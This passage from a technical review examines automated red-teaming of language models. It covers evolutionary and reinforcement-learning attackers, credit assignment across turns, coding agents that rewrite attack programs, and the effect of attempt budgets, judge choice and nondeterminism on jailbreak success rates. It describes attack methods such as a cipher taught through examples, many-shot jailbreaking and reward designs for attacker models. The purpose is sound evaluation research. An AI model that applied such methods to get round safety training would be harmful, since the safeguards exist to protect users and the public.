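| X-Teaming | 62.3% | 76.1% | 17.4% | 20.2% |
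| EvoFlint | 98.7% | 94.3% | 59.7% | 35.8% |

All four attacks used the same attacker model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 that no longer refuses requests, so the difference in results isn't due to a better attacker model. The gap over X-Teaming averages more than 28 points and ranges from 15.6 on Claude to 42.3 on GPT-5.4, though Qiao and colleagues describe it as more than 28 points on every target.

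X-Teaming also finished only 94 of the 159 behaviours on Claude before the cut-off. Its 20.2% success rate represents 19 successes, while EvoFlint had 57 on the full list. To match that, X-Teaming would have needed 38 successes on the remaining 65 behaviours, or 58%. EvoFlint would probably still have led after a complete run, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

Unequal search effort is a bigger problem, because Qiao and colleagues didn't give every method the same number of messages. EvoFlint ran up to 1,350 conversations with its 450 candidates before the final count, while the other attacks used their code's default settings. Qiao and colleagues attribute the gap to the reuse of evolved plans, but they report no run without the archive, the memory or crossover, so the extra searching could explain much of it.

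It is also unclear whether the search evolved its plans on the same behaviours used to test them. The attacker needs a concrete goal to try out a plan, and the only goals that Qiao and colleagues name are the 159 test behaviours. They could have used HarmBench's 41 tuning behaviours instead. If the plans did evolve on the 159, the results still show that the attack can elicit those behaviours, but not that a plan works on behaviours that weren't used to develop it, which is the main advantage claimed for the archive.

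The breakdown by kind of harm is probably more useful than the totals. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, EvoFlint broke 91% of the cybercrime behaviours, 9% of those about illegal activity and none about chemical and biological weapons. On GPT-5.4, it broke 88% for cybercrime, 85% for misinformation, 47% for chemical and biological weapons and 36% for illegal activity. Anthropic and OpenAI would evidently need to fix different weaknesses. Categories average about 26 behaviours, so one behaviour moves a figure by roughly four points, which is small compared with these differences. The zero for chemical and biological weapons is harder to interpret, because five generations of one search may have been too few.

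### Training the attacker

EvoFlint leaves the attacker model unchanged and improves its plans. Reinforcement learning changes the model instead.

SEMA's attacker writes a whole conversation in advance. Feng and colleagues first had to stop it refusing the job. They began its answer with a list number, which usually led it to continue the list, and then trained it on its own output. In the second stage, the attacker writes several scripts for each harmful request. The framework plays them against a practice target, and a judge model scores the last reply, $r_T$, against the original request, $q$:

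$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Alignment}(r_T,q)\,\big[\mathrm{Risk}(r_T)+\mathrm{Detail}(r_T)\big]$$

Training then makes scripts that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. It also rewards correct formatting, which keeps the scripts readable by the program.

Multiplying by the alignment score is meant to prevent goal drift, where the conversation moves to another subject. Suppose the garden centre's bot reveals MARIGOLD, and the response scores 1.0 for alignment, 0.6 for risk and 0.4 for detail, for a reward of 0.5. If the bot instead explains voucher forgery at length, the response might score 0.9 for both risk and detail but 0.1 for alignment, for a reward of 0.09. Without the alignment factor, the forgery explanation would have earned the higher reward, 0.9 compared with 0.5.

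When Feng and colleagues removed the factor, the attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, though the target refused less often. They also trained an attacker with a reward only for avoiding refusals. It learned to generate harmless questions about writing algorithms, which drew no refusals and no harmful answers.

With one try per behaviour, SEMA elicited 70.6% of the 159 HarmBench behaviours from Llama-3.1-8B and 79.8% from GPT-4.1-mini. Feng and colleagues lead with an average of 80.1% on AdvBench, but they trained SEMA on 80% of that list, so the HarmBench figures are fairer. On HarmBench, ADV-LLM, a single-turn attacker trained on a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, reached 69.2% on that model but only 29.6% on GPT-4.1-mini. Training may therefore matter more than the number of turns when the target is familiar, and SEMA's advantage appears mainly when the target changes.

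More turns helped SEMA only up to a point. With a small 3-billion-parameter attacker, results were best with scripts of up to seven turns and got worse at ten, possibly because the attacker couldn't write good scripts that long.

### Credit for individual turns

A single reward for a whole conversation gives every turn the same credit. *Not All Turns Matter* tests whether turns contribute equally to an attack's success. Its method, TRACE, removes one earlier exchange from a successful conversation, keeps the attacker's last message and has the target answer again. The harmful answer disappeared in 47.1% of these tests. The attack still worked in the rest, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that long attacks often work without about half their messages.

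The estimate needs a control, because a target can give a different answer even when nothing has changed. If the final message works 70% of the time, about 30% of turns will look essential even when none of them matters. Sampling the target's answer again with the full history would show how much of the 47.1% is due to chance.

TRACE turns the test into a credit for each turn $t$ before the last:

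$$c_t=r(x_0,y_T)-r(x_0,y'_T)$$

Here $r$ is the judge's harmfulness score for the original request $x_0$, $y_T$ is the original final reply, and $y'_T$ is the reply without turn $t$. TRACE standardizes these credits to $z_t$ and uses them to share out the reward:

$$m_t=(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,(T-1)\,\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s<T}e^{z_s}}$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how unequal the shares are. For example, removing the first turn of a four-turn conversation might lower the score by 0.6, while removing the second or third doesn't change it. With $\lambda=0.5$, the first turn then gets a weight of about 1.7 and the next two about 0.65 each. The last turn always has a weight of 1.

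Failed conversations need a different rule because there is no success to take away. TRACE assigns more of the blame to turns that were unusually harmful or harmless compared with the same stage of successful conversations, and to turns that strayed from the original request. It also penalizes every turn that draws a refusal.

The ablation shows what each part contributes. The figures average three targets and three lists of behaviours, with one try per behaviour:

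| Attacker (Qwen2.5-3B) | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.4% |
| With credit for successful turns | 77.5% |
| With blame for failed turns as well | 81.6% |
| With the refusal penalty as well | 85.0% |

Ordinary training adds 43 points, and the parts specific to TRACE add another 13. The attacker has only 3 billion parameters, so a team doesn't need a frontier model to run a strong attack. But it needs training conversations, which aren't included in the attempt count at test time.

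### Letting an agent rewrite the program

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) lets a coding agent edit the attack program itself, whereas in all the methods so far, researchers wrote the program and the search filled in the details. The agent, Claude Code, reads the results of the last run, forms a hypothesis about them, changes one Python file and starts a five-minute test. Three judge models from different companies vote on each reply. Attack success makes up 60% of the score. The rest is split equally among the variety of the prompts, their novelty, the kinds of harm covered and the number of targets broken.

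The system keeps an edit if the score rises and reverts it otherwise. The published rule compares each run with the one just before it, so an edit that follows a bad run only has to beat a low score.

Gautam and colleagues tested whether access to the code matters by restricting what the agent could change. In 30 rounds against GPT-4.1, an agent that could only adjust numbers had an average ASR over attempts of 46% in the later rounds. An agent that could also add prompt templates reached 64%, and one with full access reached 79%. The best single rounds of the last two were almost equal, at 83% and 85%, so full access seems to have helped the agent keep finding attacks more than it improved its best result. The comparison appears to rest on one run at each level of access.

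A longer search against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini began with nine familiar techniques that almost never worked. The agent then added a cipher that the prompt teaches through examples, and a method that puts many harmless questions and answers before the harmful request. Anthropic had already published on the second method, many-shot jailbreaking, in 2024, though Gautam and colleagues call both inventions. The agent's instructions also included a list of techniques and hints for frontier models. The agent may have been better at choosing and combining known ideas than at having new ones, which would still be useful to a tester. The project's two main searches cost $116 in total.

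### Collapse onto one trick

The cipher and the long series of questions produced 97% of that search's successes, even though the score rewarded variety and novelty. This is mode collapse, where a search finds something that works and keeps producing versions of it. Diversity rules help somewhat. When *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* removed its diversity rule, the measured diversity of its prompts fell from 0.81 to 0.42, and the search found failures in four categories instead of six. These counts are small, with 47 failures found with the rule and 39 without it.

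A common measure is the average distance between the embeddings of $n$ successful attacks:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

This diversity measure is easy to compute, but it can count a new cover story as a new weakness. For example, it would rate three attacks as fairly diverse if the attacker posed as a nurse, a beekeeper and a retired judge but claimed each time to have started work as a cashier that morning.

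Counting groups of similar prompts doesn't solve this. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, sorted evolving prompts into "species" so that one successful family would not take over. They ran four versions of this method and a search without species ten times each, with 2,000 prompts per run. The 50 best prompts became more alike over time in every version.

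The number of species was also a poor guide to anything else. One version put nearly all its grouped prompts into a single species, yet tied for the highest score with a version that had 21 top-scoring species on 20 topics. The first version's best-scoring prompts included 70 that belonged to no species, and 34 of these descended from one starting prompt about attacking databases. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting scores, group structure, differences in meaning and topics together. A more direct check, for a team that can change its target, is to fix the weakness behind one attack and see how many others stop working.

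### Lost intent and fooled judges

Rewriting a prompt can keep the target from refusing but lose the original aim. In Feng and colleagues' tests, ActorAttack got past gpt-oss-20b's refusals on 91.7% of HarmBench behaviours, but HarmBench's judge counted only 14.1% as successes. In one case, a request about identity theft became a question about how a famous fraudster had influenced security. The judge should therefore compare the final answer with the original behaviour. If it compares the answer with the rewritten prompt, it can count a harmless answer to a harmless question as a success.

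A search that learns from a judge's verdicts can also exploit the judge's mistakes, because it will tend to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, evolved templates for combining the turns of a conversation into one prompt and found that the judge's scores rose with the length of the prompt. Longer prompts may work better, or the judge may score them too highly.

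Researchers usually check the final attacks with a judge that took no part in the search. TRACE still outperformed the other methods when GPT-4o and Llama Guard 4 replaced the judge that had supplied its reward. EvoFlint used GPT-4o as the only judge, both during the search and in the final count. Reinforce Labs has since published a small comparison using human labels. In conversations about chemical, biological and similar weapons, EvoFlint succeeded 80% of the time and GOAT, another conversational attack, 25%. In conversations about self-harm, EvoFlint succeeded 55% of the time and GOAT 25%. Each figure is based on 20 conversations, so chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for self-harm about one time in ten. Reinforce Labs also offers EvoFlint as a testing service, and the two tools' definitions of the harms don't match exactly.

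### Overfitting to one target

An attacker trained against one model may learn weaknesses specific to that model. A TRACE attacker trained only on gpt-oss-20b broke 56.0% of behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 79.7% for one trained on Llama itself. Training on both models raised the success rate on Llama to 84.5%. The attacker trained on both also broke 93.1% of behaviours on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had not been trained on, though it had five tries at each behaviour.

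AutoRISE shows the problem with a saved set of 200 prompts from a search against four mid-level models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3. The prompts worked 88% of the time on the closely related GPT-4.1-mini, but only 21% on Grok 4 and 3% on GPT-5.2. Another set came from a harder search, whose targets included GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. It succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, compared with 1.4% and 11.0% for the best older lists. On GPT-5.2, which the harder search did not target, the set succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the best older list.

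Preferences learned on one model sometimes carry over well to another. When Zymet and colleagues trained their exploiting learner on Mistral-7B and moved it to Llama-3-70B without further training, 25.4% of its attempts succeeded. On Llama-3-70B, random pairs succeeded 8.8% of the time, and a learner trained on that model succeeded 45.0% of the time.

Transfer rates need to be compared with the attack's overall success rate on the target model. SEMA's scripts succeeded on GPT-4.1-mini 79.8% of the time overall, and those that had already worked on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 88.6% of the time, so success on the smaller model added only about nine points.

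How much this matters depends on what the test is for. The garden centre has only one bot, so its owner wants an attacker that learns that bot's particular weaknesses. A company that wants to compare several models, or reuse the attacks after an update, should keep at least one model out of the search. It should also hold back some behaviours, since an attacker can overfit to a list of requests as easily as to a model.

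## How far do the attempt budget and the judge decide the score?

Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and report very different success rates because they allow different numbers of tries or use different judges. Zhang and colleagues measured the size of these effects with MT-JailBench, a benchmark that rebuilds five conversational attacks in one program and runs them on HarmBench's 159 standard test behaviours. Qwen-2.5-32B writes the attacker's messages in every attack. The main targets are GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3.

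Each attack runs under two budgets, and both limit conversations to five turns. The abundant budget follows the attack's original paper and allows up to 50 messages per behaviour, including retries and restarts. The limited budget allows up to 10 messages, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

The attacks also use three judges. Chain of Attack and Foot-In-The-Door each have their own, which gives a yes-or-no verdict. The other three attacks share one that scores replies from 1 to 5.

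### One attack, four scores

Chain of Attack plans messages that move closer in meaning to the harmful request, and it retries or backtracks when the replies don't follow. Under its own settings and its own judge, it broke GPT-5 on 81.1% of behaviours, or 129 of 159. The limited budget cut that to 45.9%. Requiring all three judges to agree, with the abundant budget, cut it to 20.8%. With both the limited budget and the unanimous judges, it was 11.3%, or 18 behaviours.

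The table gives the ASR over behaviours for all five attacks on GPT-5:

| Attack | Own judge, abundant | Own judge, limited | All judges, abundant | All judges, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

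The two attacks that rank highest in the first column rank third and last in the final column. Crescendo moves from last to second, and on the other three targets it moves from fourth to first.

Small gaps in these results mean little. Crescendo's score on GPT-4o rose by five points when its attempt budget shrank, probably by chance. Under both restrictions, Crescendo and X-Teaming are four to eight points apart on every target, so it isn't clear which is better.

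The budget matters most for attacks that rely on starting again with a new plan. The limited setting cuts ActorBreaker from five plans to one and X-Teaming from ten to one, and their scores fell by 16 to 36 points, depending on the target. Crescendo doesn't use a set of plans, and its score changed by at most five points. The limited figures therefore roughly measure an attack's first serious attempt. They are the fairer way to compare attack methods, but a company worried about a patient attacker should want the abundant figures too. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that testers fix the attempt budgets before the test and report results at each one.

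The choice of judge made an even bigger difference for some attacks. Foot-In-The-Door's success rate fell by 59 to 69 points on every target when all three judges had to agree. In the limited setting, its success rate under Chain of Attack's judge was less than half the rate under its own judge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed alongside an attack may overfit to it.

The judges' instructions also define success differently. If the garden centre's bot declines to share the discount code but adds that staff codes are always flowers, Chain of Attack's judge might well count this as a success, since its instructions include an example of a refusal followed by related information. The five-point scale reserves its top score for replies that fulfil the request completely.

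Requiring all three judges to agree is a stricter test, but they can still all be wrong. Each is a prompt to the same model, GPT-4o, so they probably share some mistakes. The rule may also be unfair to attacks with a lenient judge, because they stop as soon as a reply passes that judge, when another turn might have produced one that passed the other two. Crescendo and X-Teaming already search for replies that pass the strictest judge.

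Later papers still mix judges. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against seven conversational attacks, using each attack's own judge. The defence, which is unrelated to the attack-training method of the same name, lowered the average ASR from 74.9% to 14.5%. The comparison is fair within each attack, but the averages combine several definitions of success.

### Which parts of an attack matter

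Zhang and colleagues then replaced individual parts of Crescendo with parts from other attacks, using GPT-4o as the target and allowing 20 messages per behaviour. Replacing the part that writes the messages lowered the ASR substantially. Changing how the attack revises a failed message or decides when to retry had smaller effects. The two best message writers, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, both read the target's replies before writing the next message.

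This test probably understates how well some of the parts work, because Zhang and colleagues had to simplify them to make them interchangeable. Chain of Attack lost its ability to backtrack, for example, and Foot-In-The-Door lost one of its two ways of revising a message. The researchers also tried only one path through the possible combinations, on one target.

A related experiment compared X-Teaming, which used a different written plan for each run, with Crescendo, which reused one set of instructions and relied on randomness in the attacker model for variety. Crescendo found most of its successes within the first few runs, while X-Teaming took more runs to reach about the same level. X-Teaming's plans produced more varied opening messages, but most of that extra variety had disappeared by later turns.

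CrescendoX combines Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying. It beat both methods on 19 of 21 targets, while plain Crescendo did better on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On Llama 4 Scout, CrescendoX reached 89.9%, compared with 64.8% for Crescendo and 59.8% for X-Teaming. On Gemini 3 Pro, it beat Crescendo by one behaviour.

Only the five-point judge scored this last experiment, and it also appears to have guided the search. X-Teaming's rules advance the conversation only when the judge's score beats the best so far, whereas Crescendo retries only after an outright refusal. CrescendoX therefore selects much more strongly for whatever this judge scores highly. In the earlier comparison, requiring all three judges to agree lowered X-Teaming's score by 3 to 14 points more than it lowered Crescendo's. A 25-point lead would probably hold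 under a different judge, but some of the narrower leads might not.

### Why a conversation is harder to judge than a reply

Suppose the garden centre's bot reveals in one reply that the code is a flower, in another that the flower is orange, and in a third that people plant it next to tomatoes. The customer now has the code, even though no reply contains it. MT-JailBench's judges receive the behaviour and one reply, so they could easily miss the leak.

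*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) builds a benchmark around such cases. It splits 253 harmful tasks for AI agents into about six subtasks each, all of which should look harmless on their own. The researchers checked this by showing each subtask to three guard models without the original task or the neighbouring steps. A judge that reads one reply at a time lacks much the same context. The rubric in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) addresses this with a separate score for a reply that contains no harmful words but conveys harmful content in the context of the full conversation.

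Partial answers are also hard to score. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three judges score every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete, usable content). A score of 3 means general information that nobody could act on directly, and an attack succeeds when at least two judges give 4 or more. The scale records how far the target went in each reply, which a yes-or-no verdict would not. But the judges read only the current reply, so a target could give away a procedure over several replies, each scored 3, without the attack counting as a success.

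A judge that reads only the last reply also misses anything the target said earlier and then took back. If the bot prints MARIGOLD in its third reply and apologizes in its fourth, the last reply looks fine. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark about everyday hazards, has a sensible rule that a later correction doesn't erase unsafe guidance. It also has a rule that later evidence doesn't make an earlier reply unsafe, which is fair to a model that couldn't have known about a danger. In a test for leaked secrets, however, the tester also wants to know whether the attacker ended up with the information, even if each reply seemed reasonable at the time.

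The obvious solution is to have the judge read the whole transcript. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, the judge gives each conversation one verdict. If it rules a conversation unsafe, it must cite the turns and passages responsible, so a person can check the verdict quickly. But the judge also reads the attacker's messages, so a cover story that fooled the target might fool the judge too.

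### Ten safe replies and one false alarm

Longer attacks also give a judge more opportunities to make mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, and the test counts a success if it flags any reply. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten safe replies is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{10}\approx 0.18$$

A target that never gave a harmful reply would therefore get an ASR of about 18%. With 50 replies, MT-JailBench's abundant budget, the ASR would be about 64%. To keep the false alarm rate for a ten-reply conversation at 2%, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of replies.

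Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misreads one reply about identity theft will probably misread the next one too, so false alarms will occur in fewer conversations than they would if errors were independent. But a larger budget still produces more false alarms, so some of the apparent benefit of extra tries may be judge error.

### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Most replies in an attack on a well-defended model are harmless. If a search collects 1,000 replies, of which 10 are harmful, a judge that catches nine of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will report about 29 successes, about 20 of them false. If the developer then fixes most of the weaknesses and a repeat search produces only two harmful replies, the judge will still report about 22 successes. False successes make up a larger share of the reported total as the target gets safer.

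An attacker that learns from the judge's mistakes makes this worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked for this with 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under five single-turn attacks. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and needs only one success. In an example with a small Gemma model, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed.

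The title refers to the finding that four common judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Their accuracy across all replies would be higher, because the researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which excludes the plain refusals that nearly any judge gets right. The result still applies to the replies that count as successes, which determine an ASR.

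Optimising against a flawed judge can still find real failures. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), people checked the replies that a judge had flagged. The learned attack's success rate fell after correction but remained clearly above that of the method it was built on. The correction uses the judge's precision $v$, which is the share of flagged replies that people confirm. The corrected ASR is an average over all the behaviours, in which a behaviour with $n$ flagged replies counts as the chance that at least one of them is a real success:

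$$1-(1-v)^n$$

If the judge's precision is 50%, one flagged reply counts as 0.5 of a success and four count as 0.94. A test that stops at the first flagged reply never collects the other three. This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent, so four nearly identical replies should count for less than 0.94.

### Using a second judge for the score

The simplest remedy is to use one judge to steer the search and another to decide the result. *ATTCK-R* (2026) uses one judge for both. Owiredu-Ashley separates the search from the judging more completely, by never giving the attacker the judges' scores.

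*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows how much a second round of judging can change the score. A fast scorer guided attacks on three Anthropic models. Five judges from different companies then reread every apparent success, and at least four had to agree to confirm it. They confirmed 93.8% of the flagged successes in one set of attacks and 15.5% in another.

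PAIR, which could send up to 96 prompts per request, had the lowest rate. Franco ran it on two models, and the judges confirmed 15.5% of its successes on Opus 4.8 and 29.6% on Fable 5, compared with 55.2% and 54.1% for an attack that rewrites each request once. More tries may have given the scorer more chances to be wrong, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

The number of votes required to count an attack as successful also changed which model looked safer. When one vote out of five was enough, attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.9% on Fable 5.1. When all five had to agree, the rates were 1.4% on Opus 4.8 and 4.1% on Fable 5.1.

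If a second judge sees only the replies the first one flagged, it can remove false successes but cannot find missed ones. Franco acknowledges this limit and treats the results as lower bounds. A tester could also send the second judge a random sample of the replies the first one did not flag.

### What agreement among judges is worth

Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, used three judges and called in a fourth when they disagreed. The test covered mistakes such as breaking a length limit, instead of harmful content, in 45 tasks given to Llama 3.1 8B. Pairs of judges agreed 80% to 87% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between −0.05 and −0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

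$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two of the judges marked 97% and 90% of replies as failures, so they would have agreed about 87.3% of the time even if they had voted at random at those rates. They actually agreed 86.7% of the time. When almost every verdict is the same, neither high agreement nor a kappa near zero is very informative.

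Khandelwal considers the split votes more informative. The judges disagreed on 33% of instruction-following tasks, 13% of tool-use tasks and none of the reasoning tasks. They cast seven pass votes in total across seven splits, so each split was two to one in favour of a failure. A majority vote would have confirmed all seven failures without the fourth judge. The figures seem to cover only the final reply for each task, after the system had confirmed a failure, and to leave out the attempts that the judges rejected. Some of the percentages fit the pilot study's 30 tasks better than the stated 45.

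Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which its judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. *SoK* had better results with a judge made of several agents that examine a reply from different angles. Its ASR was within 0.34 percentage points of the ASR from human labels, while a simple yes-or-no prompt was off by 11.66 points. The multi-agent judge needs several rounds of model calls for each reply, and its accuracy on attacks trained to fool it is still unknown.

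### The cost of strictness

Requiring more judges to agree also discards attacks that really succeeded. Suppose each of three judges catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, with independent errors. If all three must agree, they wrongly flag 0.1% of safe replies but catch 51% of harmful ones. A majority vote catches 90% and wrongly flags about 3%.

Song and colleagues had this problem with their scripted conversations. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the ASR was 83.3% when judged by Llama Guard and 26.6% when judged by a small GPT model. When people checked a sample, they agreed with Llama Guard 77% of the time and with the GPT judge only 13% of the time. All of the GPT judge's errors in that sample were successful attacks that it missed, so requiring both judges to agree would have missed them too.

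For the same reason, MT-JailBench's 11.3% for Chain of Attack isn't necessarily more accurate than its 45.9%. Without human labels, the difference measures only how much the judges disagree.

### Correcting the score with human labels

People can't read every reply, but a labelled sample makes it possible to estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe cases and misses a share $m$ of harmful ones, and it reports a success rate of $\hat p$, the corrected rate is

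$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-f}{1-f-m}$$

*ATTCK-R* provides realistic error rates for a judge: 12% for false alarms and 15% for misses, estimated from 300 conversations labelled by two doctoral students. At these rates, a reported ASR of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 25%, and a reported 12% could mean that no attack had worked.

*ATTCK-R* estimates that judge errors shift its ASR by about 2.5 percentage points. Given the judge's error rates, the shift is that small only if the true ASR is between roughly 35% and 54%, where false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. For a target with a true ASR of 5%, the measured ASR would be about 16%.

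The correction can also fail when the same error rates are applied to different models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on exam questions and found a case where applying error rates from one set of answers to both models gave the wrong winner with apparent confidence. The same could happen in red teaming. In Song and colleagues' sample, Llama Guard's false alarm rate was 60% on the DeepSeek model and 0% on GPT-4.1-mini, although some of these rates probably rest on only a few harmless replies. A tester comparing two targets should therefore label a sample of replies from each.

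Labellers need to read complete replies. Franco found that about a fifth of the confirmed successes in a small manual sample began with refusing, defensive or educational language, and most of those replies then supplied what the attacker had asked for.

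## How can a test that adapts to its target be reproduced?

Human labels can correct a judge's score only if somebody has kept the replies. If the garden centre saved every conversation from its March test, two people can read them in June and work out how often the bot really leaked MARIGOLD. They don't even need the bot. That is one kind of reproducibility, and it is much easier to achieve than the other two:

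- Re-scoring applies a judge to saved transcripts again and should give the same verdicts.
- Rerunning repeats the whole procedure on the same target and should give a similar attack success rate (ASR).
- Comparing applies the procedure to a different target and should give a number that readers can fairly set beside the old one.

Re-scoring works as well for adaptive attacks as for fixed ones, because it uses only the saved transcript. Rerunning an adaptive attack is harder, because if the target replies differently, the attacker writes a different next message. Comparing two targets is harder still, because they may receive almost entirely different attacks.

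| Source of variation | Re-scoring | Rerunning | Comparing | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's randomness, or a new judge version | Affected | Affected | Affected | Fix the version and save the verdicts |
| Target's randomness | | Affected | Affected | Several runs per probe |
| Changes to a hosted target | | Affected | Affected | Dated model names |
| Attacker's randomness, or a new attacker version | | Affected | Affected | An attacker model stored locally |
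| Tools, memory and live data | | Affected | Affected | Recorded tool results and clean accounts |
| An attacker or judge that suits one target better | | | Affected | Several attackers, and human labels for each target |

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the causes of variation in AI agents in a similar way. They point out that fixing the seed, the number that starts a random number generator, controls only some of the variation. It can't keep a web page or a database row from changing.

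### Temperature zero

One possible solution is to remove the randomness. A language model writes one token at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice. In theory, a model at temperature zero always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always gets the same reply.

A language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from September 2025, describes sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

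The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds the numbers inside the model. The server's load can therefore change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

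When the software kept the order the same, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software runs more slowly, and in a test on a smaller model the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, so replies can repeat even above temperature zero.

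This helps only people who run the model themselves. Hosted services offer no such guarantee, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values. Some newer models don't accept the setting. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message rejecting any temperature other than the default of 1.

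Lower temperatures make refusals steadier. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, while ten or more tries gave 98% reliability. A flipped refusal matters more in a conversation because it becomes part of the history for every later turn.

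But temperature zero can also make the score less accurate. Suppose a probe gets the discount code 30% of the time at the bot's normal settings, and success depends only on whether the bot's first token is "yes" or "no". At temperature zero the bot always picks "no", so the test misses the weakness. A probe that works 60% of the time would appear to always work. *GYROval* cites an example by Miller in which moving to temperature zero triples the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4. It is usually better to test at the settings customers get and run each probe several times.

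### Hosted models that change or disappear

A provider can change a model's output without changing its name. The 3 November entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announces that text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark. The watermark probably has little effect on refusals. However, text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack it if the request sets its own temperature, so a tester who does this may be testing slightly different output from what ordinary users receive.

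Some changes are harder to confirm. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes weeks of complaints that Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse. Anthropic denied that any changes were meant to redirect computing power to other projects. A customer who had run the same saved tests every week would have had some evidence of whether the model had got worse.

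To make a test easier to reproduce, a tester should record the target model's dated name where one exists. OpenAI, for example, lists GPT-5.5 both as "gpt-5.5" and as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". Even with a dated name, the filters and hardware around the model may still change. OpenAI also retires models, and it announced that it would shut down "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" on 10 August 2026. Once a target is gone, nobody can rerun the test, and the saved transcripts are the only remaining evidence.

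### Maiorano's frozen mutations

A tester can make an adaptive attack repeatable by letting it adapt once and saving the text it produces. Maiorano did this in the follow-up to the 17-probe study to test whether Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety training stops attacks when the phrase filter in front of the model is switched off.

The test started from 45 probes. Seven came from the earlier study, 25 used encoding, odd formatting and similar tricks to get past the filter, and 13 asked for something harmful in plain language. Gemini wrote five paraphrases of each. PAIR, with Gemini as the attacker, then refined the 25 filter-evading probes for up to five rounds, using replies from a dummy application with no defences.

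Maiorano saved all the variants before sending any to the real target, and recorded a hash of the probe file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character does. Each run starts by checking the hash and stops if it doesn't match. The suite then sent the saved messages to the real target, with Gemini at temperature 0.7, in five separate runs.

PAIR refined its prompts against the dummy application to avoid a circular test. Five rounds against Gemini would have tuned the prompts to defeat the safety training that the study was meant to measure. But the dummy never refuses, so PAIR got no feedback on what Gemini would refuse. Maiorano gives this as the reason for not using PAIR on the plain-language probes, where it would amount to paraphrasing. The same objection seems to apply to the other 25 probes, since their feedback came from the same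 dummy.

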